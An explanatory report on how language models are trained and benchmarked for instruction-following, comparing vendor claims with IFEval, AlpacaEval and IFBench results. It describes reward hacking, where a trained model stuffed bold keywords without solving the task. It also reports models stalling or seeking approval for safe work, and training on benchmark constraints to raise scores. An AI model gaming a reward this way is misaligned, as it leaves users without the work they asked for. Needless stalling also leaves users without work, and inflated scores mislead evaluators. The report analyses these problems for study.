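# Does a language model's advertised instruction-following hold across prompting settings?

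## What does it mean for a model to follow instructions, and how is it measured?

Instruction-following is a language model's ability to do what a written request asks. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft letters and write code in response to requests typed in ordinary words. Companies that sell these models usually say that the new version follows instructions better than the old one, and they cite a score. To interpret that score, a reader needs to know how a model comes to follow requests, the different ways of giving it a request, and what the testers count as success.

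### From predicting text to answering requests

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because the web is full of quiz lists. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described this mismatch between predicting text and answering people, and a remedy for it, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to do what a request says.

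Their method had three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, pushed GPT-3 towards higher-scoring answers. The contractors preferred the resulting model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. However, its scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training recovered much of the loss.

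Later recipes often drop the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization. They also add a stage that *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and sets the reward, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result. When *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies this to instruction following, each training prompt has up to five constraints, which are requirements the answer can meet or break, such as "at most 100 words". The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Some of these constraints come from IFEval, the benchmark later used to measure the result, so a high score may partly reflect practice on those constraints.

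In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sums up the training sequence by saying that models learn form from example answers, taste from preference training, and judgment from checkable rewards. This summary is a bit too neat, but it suggests why the stages affect different scores.

### One task, four ways of asking

The prompting setting is everything about how a request reaches the model, including its wording, examples, standing instructions, length and number of turns. An example of a small task is deciding whether a customer's review is positive or negative and answering in one word.

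| Prompting setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot (no solved examples) | "Is this review positive or negative? Answer in one word. Review: The kettle leaked on day one." |
| Few-shot (several solved examples) | The same question, then "Boils fast, looks lovely: positive" and "The lid snapped off: negative", then the kettle review with the label left blank |
| With a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Standing text that asks for a one-word verdict on every review; the user sends only the kettle review |
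| With reasoning | The zero-shot request plus "think it through first", or the unchanged request with the model's reasoning mode switched on |

The few-shot version suits a base model, which only has to continue a list whose last label is missing. Using it can therefore affect comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt.

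In reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate thinking before its answer. If the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes) counted that thinking, no one-word answer would ever pass. Ettinger and colleagues remove the thinking before scoring. But if the user asks for reasoning in the prompt, the reasoning normally appears in the visible answer, so "answer in one word" conflicts with "think it through first".

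Benchmark tables report these choices in small print. Lambert and colleagues tested their two smaller models with eight solved examples for grade-school mathematics, fifteen for a trivia test and none for a broad exam of academic knowledge. A year later, Ettinger and colleagues at the same institute ran their whole chat suite zero-shot, meaning without solved examples. A reader who compares scores across the two reports is therefore comparing prompting settings as well as models.

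### Three abilities with one name

"Follows instructions better" can mean that the model more often meets explicit constraints, such as a request to use no commas. IFEval uses code to check whether responses meet constraints like this.

Following instructions can also mean giving answers that a judge prefers. AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), is a cheap way to test this. The model under test and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. A model compared with itself gets 50% by construction.

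The judge favors longer answers, though. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model itself to be as concise as possible, its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%, so it lost more than half its score by following the instruction. When they asked for as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. The correction narrows the range of win rates to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

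Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses people as judges. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor writes any prompt, sees two answers side by side from models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". Arena's *FAQ* says that the site turns votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Arena lists a public model after at least 1,000 votes. It also lets the provider choose a system prompt for the model, so voters may be rating the model together with that prompt.

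In the remaining and oldest sense, a model follows instructions when it solves a task from a plain-language description. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, contrast this with the earlier practice of training a system on many labelled examples of one task, which left it able to handle only that task. Early instruction tuning was meant to remove this limit, and its advertised result was a zero-shot gain on unseen tasks. *Enhancing AI Performance through Instruction Tuning* (2024), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes the best-known case, Google's FLAN. The researchers trained a base model on many datasets phrased as instructions, held out whole types of task, and tested the model on those. FLAN with no examples beat a comparison model that had several. A version trained on the same data without the instructions scored about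 20 points lower than FLAN.

A model can raise its zero-shot score largely by learning the answer format, without understanding instructions better. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a small model on very few examples per task, and its score on unseen classification tasks rose from about 13% to 43%. A baseline that knew only the permitted labels and guessed among them at random scored 42.6%. Most of the model's gain seems to have come from learning what an answer should look like, since the share of its answers that used a permitted label rose from 27% to 97%. With 200 examples per task the model reached 52%, so format did not explain all of the improvement. Kung and Peng did not study models trained on human feedback.

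### Gaining on one and losing on another

Suppose a user asks an old and a new version of a model for three uses of vinegar in at most 50 words. The old version gives a bare list of 40 words. The new one explains three uses well and adds a tip about marble worktops, but takes 110 words. Both complete the task, and many judges would prefer the new answer, but a constraint checker would pass only the old one. The vendor can truthfully announce an improvement even though the new version breaks the product of a developer whose text box holds 50 words.

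Something like this shows up in real training runs. Ettinger and colleagues scored the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each stage:

| After training on | IFEval (constraints) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (judge) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 87.7 | 42.2 | 74.4 |
| Preferences | 87.3 | 69.7 | 86.6 |
| Checkable rewards | 88.8 | 59.8 | 93.4 |

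Preference training raised the judge-based score by 27.5 points but had no measurable effect on constraints, where the 0.4-point difference is about two of IFEval's 541 prompts and therefore noise. The last stage then lowered the judge-based score by ten points and raised the mathematics score by nearly seven. A given stage doesn't always move scores in the same direction. In the largest Tülu 3 model, preference training raised AlpacaEval from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered MATH from 63.4 to 59.9.

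Rankings between companies' models can also change with the benchmark. In the comparison by Lambert and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on IFEval, 88.0 to 66.9, but lost on AlpacaEval, 33.4 to 38.7. Which model follows instructions better depends on whether the buyer needs valid output or pleasant prose. Ouyang and colleagues found the same split in 2022, when they trained GPT-3 on the FLAN collection of tasks and tested it on requests from real customers. Against a baseline trained on example answers alone, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and InstructGPT won 73.4%.

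### How IFEval works

Vendors and researchers quote IFEval more than any other constraint test. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, designed it to need neither human raters nor a judge model, so it uses only requirements that a short program can verify. It has 25 types of requirement, including word, sentence and paragraph counts, required and forbidden keywords, all capitals, no commas, valid JSON (a data format), and an answer entirely in a given language.

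The researchers built each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to a plain task. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and then to rephrase the remaining prompts so that a tested model could not succeed merely by recognizing one stock wording. They then checked and edited the prompts by hand. The final set has 541 prompts, all zero-shot and each a single message with a single reply.

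Grading can be strict or loose. Strict grading runs the checking program on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. This can be harsh. For example, if the user wants the email to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. Loose grading therefore also checks edited copies of the answer. It deletes the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, which gives eight versions including the original. A constraint counts as followed if any version passes the check.

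Each form of grading yields two percentages. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer met every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues call instruction-level, is the share of individual constraints met across all prompts.

One of the 541 prompts asks for a description of the Pixel 3A smartphone in at least 400 words, with the entire response inside double quotation marks. Suppose a model opens with the line "Sure, here is a product description:" and follows it with 430 words in quotation marks. Under strict grading, the response meets the length constraint but fails the quotation mark constraint because it begins with the word "Sure". Under loose grading, the checker also tests a copy without the first line. That copy begins and ends with a quotation mark, so both constraints pass.

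| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Constraint-level | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

If the quoted description is shortened to 396 words, the six-word opening line brings the total to 402. The original answer then meets the length constraint, and the copy without the opening line meets the quotation-mark constraint. Loose grading passes the prompt even though no single version meets both constraints, because it looks for a passing version separately for each one. Zhou and colleagues warn of a related false pass, where deleting a line changes the word count, and they offer the loose figure as a complement to the strict one.

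On the full test in late 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% (strict) and 79.3% (loose) at the prompt level, and 83.6% (strict) and 85.4% (loose) at the constraint level. The prompt-level scores are lower because a response that misses one constraint fails the whole prompt. If a model meets each constraint 83.6% of the time, and misses are independent, it meets all the constraints in a three-constraint prompt only about 58% of the time.

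Papers differ in which figure they report as the IFEval score. Lambert and colleagues report the prompt-level loose score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses prompt-level strict in its main text, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four figures, which for GPT-4 would give 81.3%. The same GPT-4 answers can therefore score anywhere from 77% to 85%, a wider gap than the improvement many new-model announcements report. An IFEval score is hard to compare with others unless the paper says which figure it is.

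The checker also ignores everything it has no code to check. One sample prompt in the paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires the answer to include the name, location and year in under 487 words. Only the word limit counts towards the score, so a reply with the wrong name, or even one on another subject, would pass if it were short enough. Checking so little makes the test easy to run and repeat, but the best models already score close to the maximum. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*.

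## What do vendors say about instruction-following, and on what evidence?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it described the model as "substantially better at following instructions". It then warned that prompts written for earlier models "can sometimes now produce unexpected results", because those models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 takes them literally. Anthropic advises users to re-tune their prompts and their harnesses, the software around a model that supplies it with files, tools and standing instructions.

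Other vendors also often pair a claim with a warning. The claim is usually a comparison with the previous model, sometimes backed by a benchmark score or a customer's testimonial. The warning tends to be in a guide for developers.

### Comparisons without a number

Anthropic lists the Opus 4.7 instruction-following claim among notes from its own early testing. It gives no score and names no test, prompting setting or grader, so an outsider has no evidence to look up. For the office-work claim two items further down, it does cite evidence that can be looked up: a finance evaluation and GDPval-AA, a third party's test of professional tasks.

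OpenAI has claimed better instruction following for several models. In December 2025, *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) advertised "stronger instruction following". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* lists improved instruction following among that model's changes and says the model interprets prompts in a "literal and thorough manner". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as stronger at general instruction following than the company's previous models, again without a figure.

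A claim that a model follows instructions "better than the previous model" doesn't tell developers how often it still fails. Suppose an application handles 10,000 messages a day, and the new model halves the old one's failure rate. If the old model broke an instruction in 20% of messages, 1,000 failures a day remain. If the old rate was 2%, 100 remain. Only the lower rate might be good enough for the application to run unattended.

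Companies have also changed what they mean by "instruction-following." For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, it meant keeping closely to the words of the prompt. For a later model, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advertises, under strong instruction following, that a brief instruction now steers most behaviors, so the developer need not list each one. Anthropic reports that a short request for brevity works as well as naming every long-winded habit separately. This is close to the opposite skill, since the model has to extend an instruction to cases the developer never wrote down.

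OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* similarly advertises "intent understanding", the ability to infer the user's underlying goal from context. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a table of differences between models lists literal instruction following for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not for the newer Opus and Fable models. A customer moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 may therefore find that "better instruction-following" has a different meaning. In the same document, Anthropic advises readers to treat a technique that names one model as measured on that model, and to recheck it before using it on another.

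### What customers vouch for

Vendors quote customers, who are at least outside the company. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, says the model was a significant improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks in Harvey's early testing. He praises Astra for separating documents from established records and for exposing unsupported assumptions. Those are strengths in legal judgment, and a model that has them may still exceed a word limit. Another customer on the page reports top results on its internal coding benchmarks, but outsiders can't rerun them and don't know which system prompt or reasoning setting the customer used.

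In a separate post, OpenAI claims that Astra is better at following a company's voice and templates. This claim bears more directly on instruction-following, and a buyer could check it fairly easily by having the old and new models draft the same fifty documents and counting departures from the template.

In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) says the launch testimonials for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are about solving hard problems and understanding what the user intends. Mowshowitz also calls them "still AI-written", but gives no proof. Even if the customers wrote them themselves, the vendor chose which customers to quote. A testimonial is decent evidence that the model worked for one customer in one setting, but it doesn't show how many others tried the model and were disappointed.

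### Warnings in the developer guides

The guides are often more informative than the announcements, because they are meant to keep customers' products working. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-5.5 is "not a drop-in replacement" for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and advises them to start from the smallest prompt that works instead of carrying over every old instruction. It says developers wrote out the process in detail because earlier models needed more guidance, but with GPT-5.5 that detail can add noise or make answers mechanical. OpenAI also cautions that a higher reasoning effort (the setting for how much the model reasons before it answers) can lower output quality when the prompt has conflicting instructions.

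The GPT-5.6 guide contains the only substantial measurement in this group. In a sample of internal runs with coding agents, which are models that edit and run code on their own, OpenAI found that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the amount of text processed by 41–66%. OpenAI calls the ranges directional. It doesn't give the number of runs or make clear whether 10–15% means percentage points or a relative gain. The scores measure performance on coding tasks, so they don't show that the agents obeyed any particular instruction more often.

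Still, if shortening the system prompt alone can move a score by that much, any comparison between an old model and a new one depends on which prompt the tester used. A prompt tuned for one model will tend to favor that model. A vendor that calls its new model "better" could mean either of two things. Testing both models on the old prompt shows what customers get if they upgrade and change nothing, while giving each model its own best prompt shows what they could get after some work.

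OpenAI says that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions that the developer expected it to carry out, and advises stating each rule once. Such advice can change after a model's release. *GPT-5.6's New Prompting Guide* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI updated its guidance on July 22, 2026.

OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions stored in files, which the user may have forgotten about. Coding agents read "skills", which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work, and a file called AGENTS.md that sets rules for a project. OpenAI says unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make Astra pause and block the work early. For example, a skill from last year might say "confirm before editing any file", while the user now types "fix the failing tests and don't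 stop until they pass". A model less sensitive to the skill would keep working, whereas a more sensitive one may stop for confirmation. OpenAI recommends stating explicitly that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's, and suggests having the model name the file and quote the line that made it stop.

*Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, a post by Provencher on OpenAI's developer blog, says that revisiting old instructions has been worthwhile at every release and is "more important than ever" with this one. At least one user, who writes the newsletter Creator Economy, also mentions removing outdated and conflicting instructions for Astra, but decided to keep the older GPT-5.6 Sol for most work that relies on skills because it was "more predictable at following my rules". The same user reports not having had this trouble with Sol or Claude Fable. This is one person's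 impression with no count behind it, but it concerns the same setting that OpenAI warns about.

Anthropic gives similar warnings for its newer models. It says that skills developed for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Claude Fable 5 and can degrade its output. It suggests that developers consider deleting old instructions where the default behavior is better. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on reviewing old instructions, for anyone who carries over a system prompt, skills or a harness from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic also advises developers to retest their effort settings, because the same label can stand for a different amount of thinking in each model.

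In the Fable 5.2 guide, Anthropic also reports that in its own testing, telling the model to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Vendors seldom publish a failure this specific and name the setting where it occurs. Anthropic adds that the model sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, more often at low and medium effort.

These warnings are informative because not every release comes with one. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic expects existing Fable 5 prompts to perform well on the new model without changes, though it did rewrite some of its own. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared leaked copies of the two versions' system prompts. The older prompt required prose for reports and explanations, with no bullet points unless the person asked for a list or ranking.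 The newer one is shorter and allows lists whenever they make complicated content clearer. Breunig reads the differences as a sign that both model quirks and product design keep changing. We can't tell from the wording alone which of the two led to this edit, and Anthropic may just have wanted Claude's answers to look different.

A customer's prompt can stop working well even if the model follows instructions as well as before, because an instruction's effect depends on the model's default behavior. For example, a developer who followed OpenAI's advice on the line "Be concise" could have deleted it, restored it and deleted it again within a few months. GPT-5.5 was already direct by default and GPT-5.6 was more concise still, so OpenAI suggested checking whether the line was making answers too short. GPT-6 Astra then tended toward detailed, heavily formatted responses, and OpenAI told developers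 who wanted something else to specify it. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the newer model is concise by default again and that OpenAI suggests revisiting "be concise" prompts.

### One prompt, read loosely and literally

Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, a tutorial for ordinary users, says the model may now follow the instructions "be brief" and "skip the obvious parts" more precisely. Suppose a letting agent has used both for months in this prompt: "Summarize this inspection report for the landlord. Be brief. Skip the obvious parts. Flag any problems in the kitchen." The inspection report mentions a blocked sink and a cracked tile in the kitchen, damp in the bathroom, and a dead smoke alarm in the hall.

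An older model that interprets the prompt loosely writes 140 words, covering the kitchen and adding the damp and the smoke alarm, which a landlord would want to know about. A model that interprets it literally writes one sentence about the sink and the tile, as the prompt asked, and leaves out the damp and the smoke alarm.

The agent then rewrites the prompt: "Summarize this inspection report for the landlord in at most 60 words. List every problem in any room, safety hazards first." The results might look like this:

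| | Model that reads loosely | Model that reads literally |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 140 words, mentions the alarm | 15 words, omits the alarm |
| Rewritten prompt | 95 words, mentions the alarm | 55 words, mentions the alarm |

With the rewritten prompt, the literal model does better because it includes everything and keeps to the limit. A vendor whose test prompts state their full requirements would see this improvement. The agent who upgrades without changing the prompt gets the result in the first row, where the new model drops the one item that could save a life. So a vendor can truthfully say both that a model follows instructions better and that it may break existing prompts.

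The literal model followed the wording of the old prompt more closely, but the loose model came closer to what the agent was trying to get done, by partly ignoring that wording. Which model followed the instruction better depends on whether the instruction is the wording or the goal, and a program like IFEval's checker can only grade the wording.

Literal instruction-following also exposes contradictions that nobody had noticed in a prompt. A shop's system prompt may say "answer in one sentence" near the top and "always give the full returns policy" two pages later. If a model follows instructions loosely, it drops one of these without saying so, and customers never complain. A model that tries to follow both has to break one, write an extremely long sentence, or stop and ask for clarification.

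### Was Opus 4.7 a regression?

After the release, some users complained online that Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6 at following instructions. They said it ignored instructions, skipped work, and tended to try to end sessions before they had finished. Other users reported a clear improvement. The model's defenders replied that much of the trouble came from prompts tuned for earlier models, and that it worked better when users explained why a task mattered. Some also argued that a capable assistant shouldn't carry out every poor instruction to the letter. They more or less accepted the complaint and disputed only whether the behavior was a fault.

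A more literal reading of prompts explains some of these reports well, such as a summary that comes out too short or a check the model no longer makes because the prompt never mentioned it. It does not explain why a model would skip steps that the user had written out in full, since a model that takes instructions more literally should carry out those steps more reliably than before.

Changed defaults may explain more. Anthropic writes in *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 16, 2026) that the model uses tools less often than Opus 4.6, hands less work to subagents (helper copies of the model), and gives shorter answers to simple questions. Unless asked to search the web, it is also more likely to answer from what it already has, according to the tutorial. A user whose prompt says "tell me the current price" may have relied on Opus 4.6 to look it up. If Opus 4.7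 answers from memory, the answer looks careless, even though the user never asked for a search. If the prompt says "search the web for the current price" and the model doesn't search, it has failed to follow an instruction.

The extended thinking switch also changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In Opus 4.7, turning it on lets the model decide how much to think about each question, and some users blamed poor answers on too little thinking. The early deployment also had bugs, so a complaint from the first week may describe a fault that Anthropic soon fixed.

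The complaints mostly lack the exact prompt, the settings, and several runs of the same request on both versions, all of which are needed to tell these causes apart. A user who has kept an old prompt can run the test. If the old prompt fails on the new model but a clearer version succeeds, the defenders are right about that case. If the new model still fails to follow an explicit instruction after repeated runs of the rewritten prompt, and Opus 4.6 still follows it, the new model is worse for that request (a negative flip), regardless of its average performance.

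"Change your prompt" is reasonable advice, but as the answer to every complaint it is a weak defense of the original claim, because almost any failure can be blamed on wording after the fact. The customer also has to do the rewriting, sometimes across dozens of prompts that worked the week before.

### Where the published scores come from

A benchmark score should be stronger evidence than a comparison or a testimonial, provided the reader knows who produced it. For leading models, it is usually the vendor. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiled scores for 34 models that ten companies released between June 2024 and March 2026. Amin ran no tests and took the figures from the companies' own documents and verified leaderboard entries. Amin describes scores at this level as "predominantly self-reported", without giving a percentage, and says independent checks arrive weeks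 to months after a release. Many customers will have decided whether to upgrade by then.

A self-reported score can be accurate, but the company also picks the setting, which can matter a lot. Amin compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with what their coding scores would predict. For GPT-5.4, the difference changed by 7.8 points when the same model, with no retraining, ran at extra-high reasoning effort instead of standard. A score obtained at the highest effort is therefore weak evidence of what a customer gets at a cheaper level.

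There is much less evidence on instruction-following. Amin's main analysis uses coding and science tests, and only four of the leading models had IFEval scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both scored 94.0%, and MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model like Kimi, scored 87.5%. Amin doesn't record which of IFEval's four figures these are, so the two models at 94.0% may not be tied.

Some developers of open models disclose far more, as in the Olmo 3 report. Its figures are also self-reported, but readers can see what they measure.

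Opus 4.6 scored 94.0% on IFEval, so Opus 4.7 could gain at most six points there. If Opus 4.7 is "substantially better" at following instructions, as Anthropic says, most of the improvement has to be in something harder than IFEval tasks like omitting commas and counting words. Independent scores on IFBench, a newer test built from less familiar constraints, are among the few public figures relevant to that claim.

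## Does a high score carry over to kinds of instruction the model has not practised?

IFEval's 25 types of constraint have been public since 2023, and most of what a customer asks for isn't among them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second benchmark, IFBench, to test how well models meet constraints they have not trained on. Some models with only two billion parameters were already scoring above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

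### What is in IFBench

IFBench has 58 types of constraint. The researchers collected some from language model users outside the team and wrote others themselves to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a short program could check. Some resemble office work, such as filling in a fixed template, producing seven rows of comma-separated data, or picking one of several options without explaining the choice. Others are more like games, such as using only words whose length is a prime number, including ten palindromes, or indenting each line further than the last so that the answer looks like stairs.

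Most prompts attach one or two constraints to a real request from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers used requests missing from the public release, so that models could not have trained on them. People then checked that every constraint suited its request, so that a request for a summary, for example, would not come with a coding constraint. The final set has 300 prompts and uses the same strict and loose grading as IFEval.

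Suppose a user asks a model how a kettle works and requires each sentence to have exactly two more words than the one before. The model outputs: "Current heats a metal coil. The coil then warms the surrounding water. Once the water boils, a switch cuts the power." The program counts 5, 7 and 9 words, so the answer passes. If the answer had ended with "cuts power", the last sentence would have 8 words and the answer would fail. As with IFEval, nonsense with the right counts would also pass.

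### Overfitting, or just harder constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints better than the general skill of following instructions. They cite the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers generated training examples from IFEval's own constraint types. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

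Overfitting can't explain the whole gap, because the researchers deliberately chose hard constraints for IFBench. An earlier training stage of the same Tülu model scored 45% on IFBench's counting constraints but only 7% on its word constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Even a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably be better at avoiding commas than at including ten palindromes.

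The better evidence comes from experiments that controlled what a model practised. In one, researchers changed only the numbers in the constraints. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the tested range. The switch shouldn't have mattered much if the models had learned to count sentences. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

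In another experiment, the researchers wrote 29 new constraint types for training and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. Training on all of them gave the highest IFEval score, but the number of IFEval types had less effect on the IFBench score. A vendor that trains on IFEval's constraint types can therefore raise its IFEval score without improving much on unfamiliar constraints.

### Rewarding only what a program can check

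The researchers then tried to train the general skill with reinforcement learning on checkable constraints. They built 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most runs, each with one or more constraints from IFEval's list or their own list of 29. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program rewarded each answer for the constraints it met.

They also tried a mixed reward, which adds a reward model's rating of the whole answer. The table shows results for both rewards, with training starting from the preference-trained Tülu model.

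| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraints rewarded alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

When the model was rewarded only for meeting constraints, its IFBench score rose by 19 points, so some of the skill carried over. Variety in training also helped, as training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

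However, some of the "unseen" test constraints closely resemble the training constraints. Both lists include putting a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, in almost identical wording. Training also included writing one palindrome and using no word twice, while IFBench includes writing ten palindromes and limiting how often any word repeats. Part of the 19 points may come from practice on these similar constraints. In a separate comparison on the same training prompts, reinforcement learning beat direct preference optimization by ten points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3), or about four prompts out of 300.

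The training made the answers themselves worse. The AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, which Pyatkin and colleagues describe as slight harm. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only about one to two points. When GPT-4.1 rated answers against the original request with the constraint removed, it gave higher ratings to those the model wrote before the training.

In one extreme example, the prompt poses a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and requires at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it was supposed to represent.

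The mixed reward was meant to stop that. If an answer earns any points for constraints, it gets 1 extra point when the reward model rates it above a threshold and loses half a point otherwise. On a prompt with one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets the constraint gets 2, a bad answer that meets it gets 0.5, and a good answer that misses it gets 0. So a keyword-stuffed answer still scores higher than a useful answer that misses the constraint, though much lower than a useful answer that meets it. In the experiment, the mixed reward restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three quarters of the IFBench gain. The mixed run may have been shorter, so restoring the AlpacaEval score may not require losing this much of the IFBench gain.

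In another run, a model learned to follow constraints well but was a poor general assistant. The researchers trained a base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on constraints without first teaching it to hold a conversation. It scored 53.7% on IFBench, ahead of GPT-4.1, but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval.

### How current models score

IFBench's makers work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In May 2026, the institute published scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers (Ai2, 2026). According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs 294 questions zero-shot, five times each, with loose grading, and counts an answer only if it meets every constraint. The company also combines several benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index, which then included IFBench.

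| Model | IFBench | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 82.9% | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high reasoning) | 75.9% | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning) | 73.9% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | between 54.3% and 58.6% | 57 |

Ai2 gives a single range for three Claude models, which score within 4.3 points of one another: Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and the small Haiku 4.5. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also scores level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.2%. When a company's small and large models score alike and its rivals' models score 20 points higher, the difference probably comes more from how each company trains its models than from how capable they are. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis similarly says in the post that most labs focus on coding and tool use, and that precise instruction-following rarely improves as a by-product.

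The post also said that IFBench had not saturated, meaning that scores had not bunched so near the top that the test could no longer separate good models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from the Intelligence Index "due to saturation". In the May figures, that description fits the Grok, Gemini and GPT models in the table, which score within nine points of one another, but it fits the Claude models poorly.

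Artificial Analysis still runs the test on new releases as a standalone benchmark. In late November 2026, its results page, *IFBench Benchmark*, listed Grok 4.3 (at medium reasoning) first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The gap is about one question, so the three are effectively tied. The top score has barely changed since May. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 is in the top three, but I would not read much into that, since a few points at the top may depend on ambiguous questions or the reasoning setting.

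### A failed claim or a contrived test?

Anthropic called Opus 4.7 substantially better at following instructions than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In Ai2's later independent test on IFBench, Opus 4.7 scored at least 17 points below GPT-5.5 and at most 4.3 points above Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older Claude model. These results don't contradict Anthropic's claim, because Ai2 gives no score for Opus 4.6. But a buyer who took the announcement to cover unfamiliar constraints would have been wrong, at least for the kind in IFBench.

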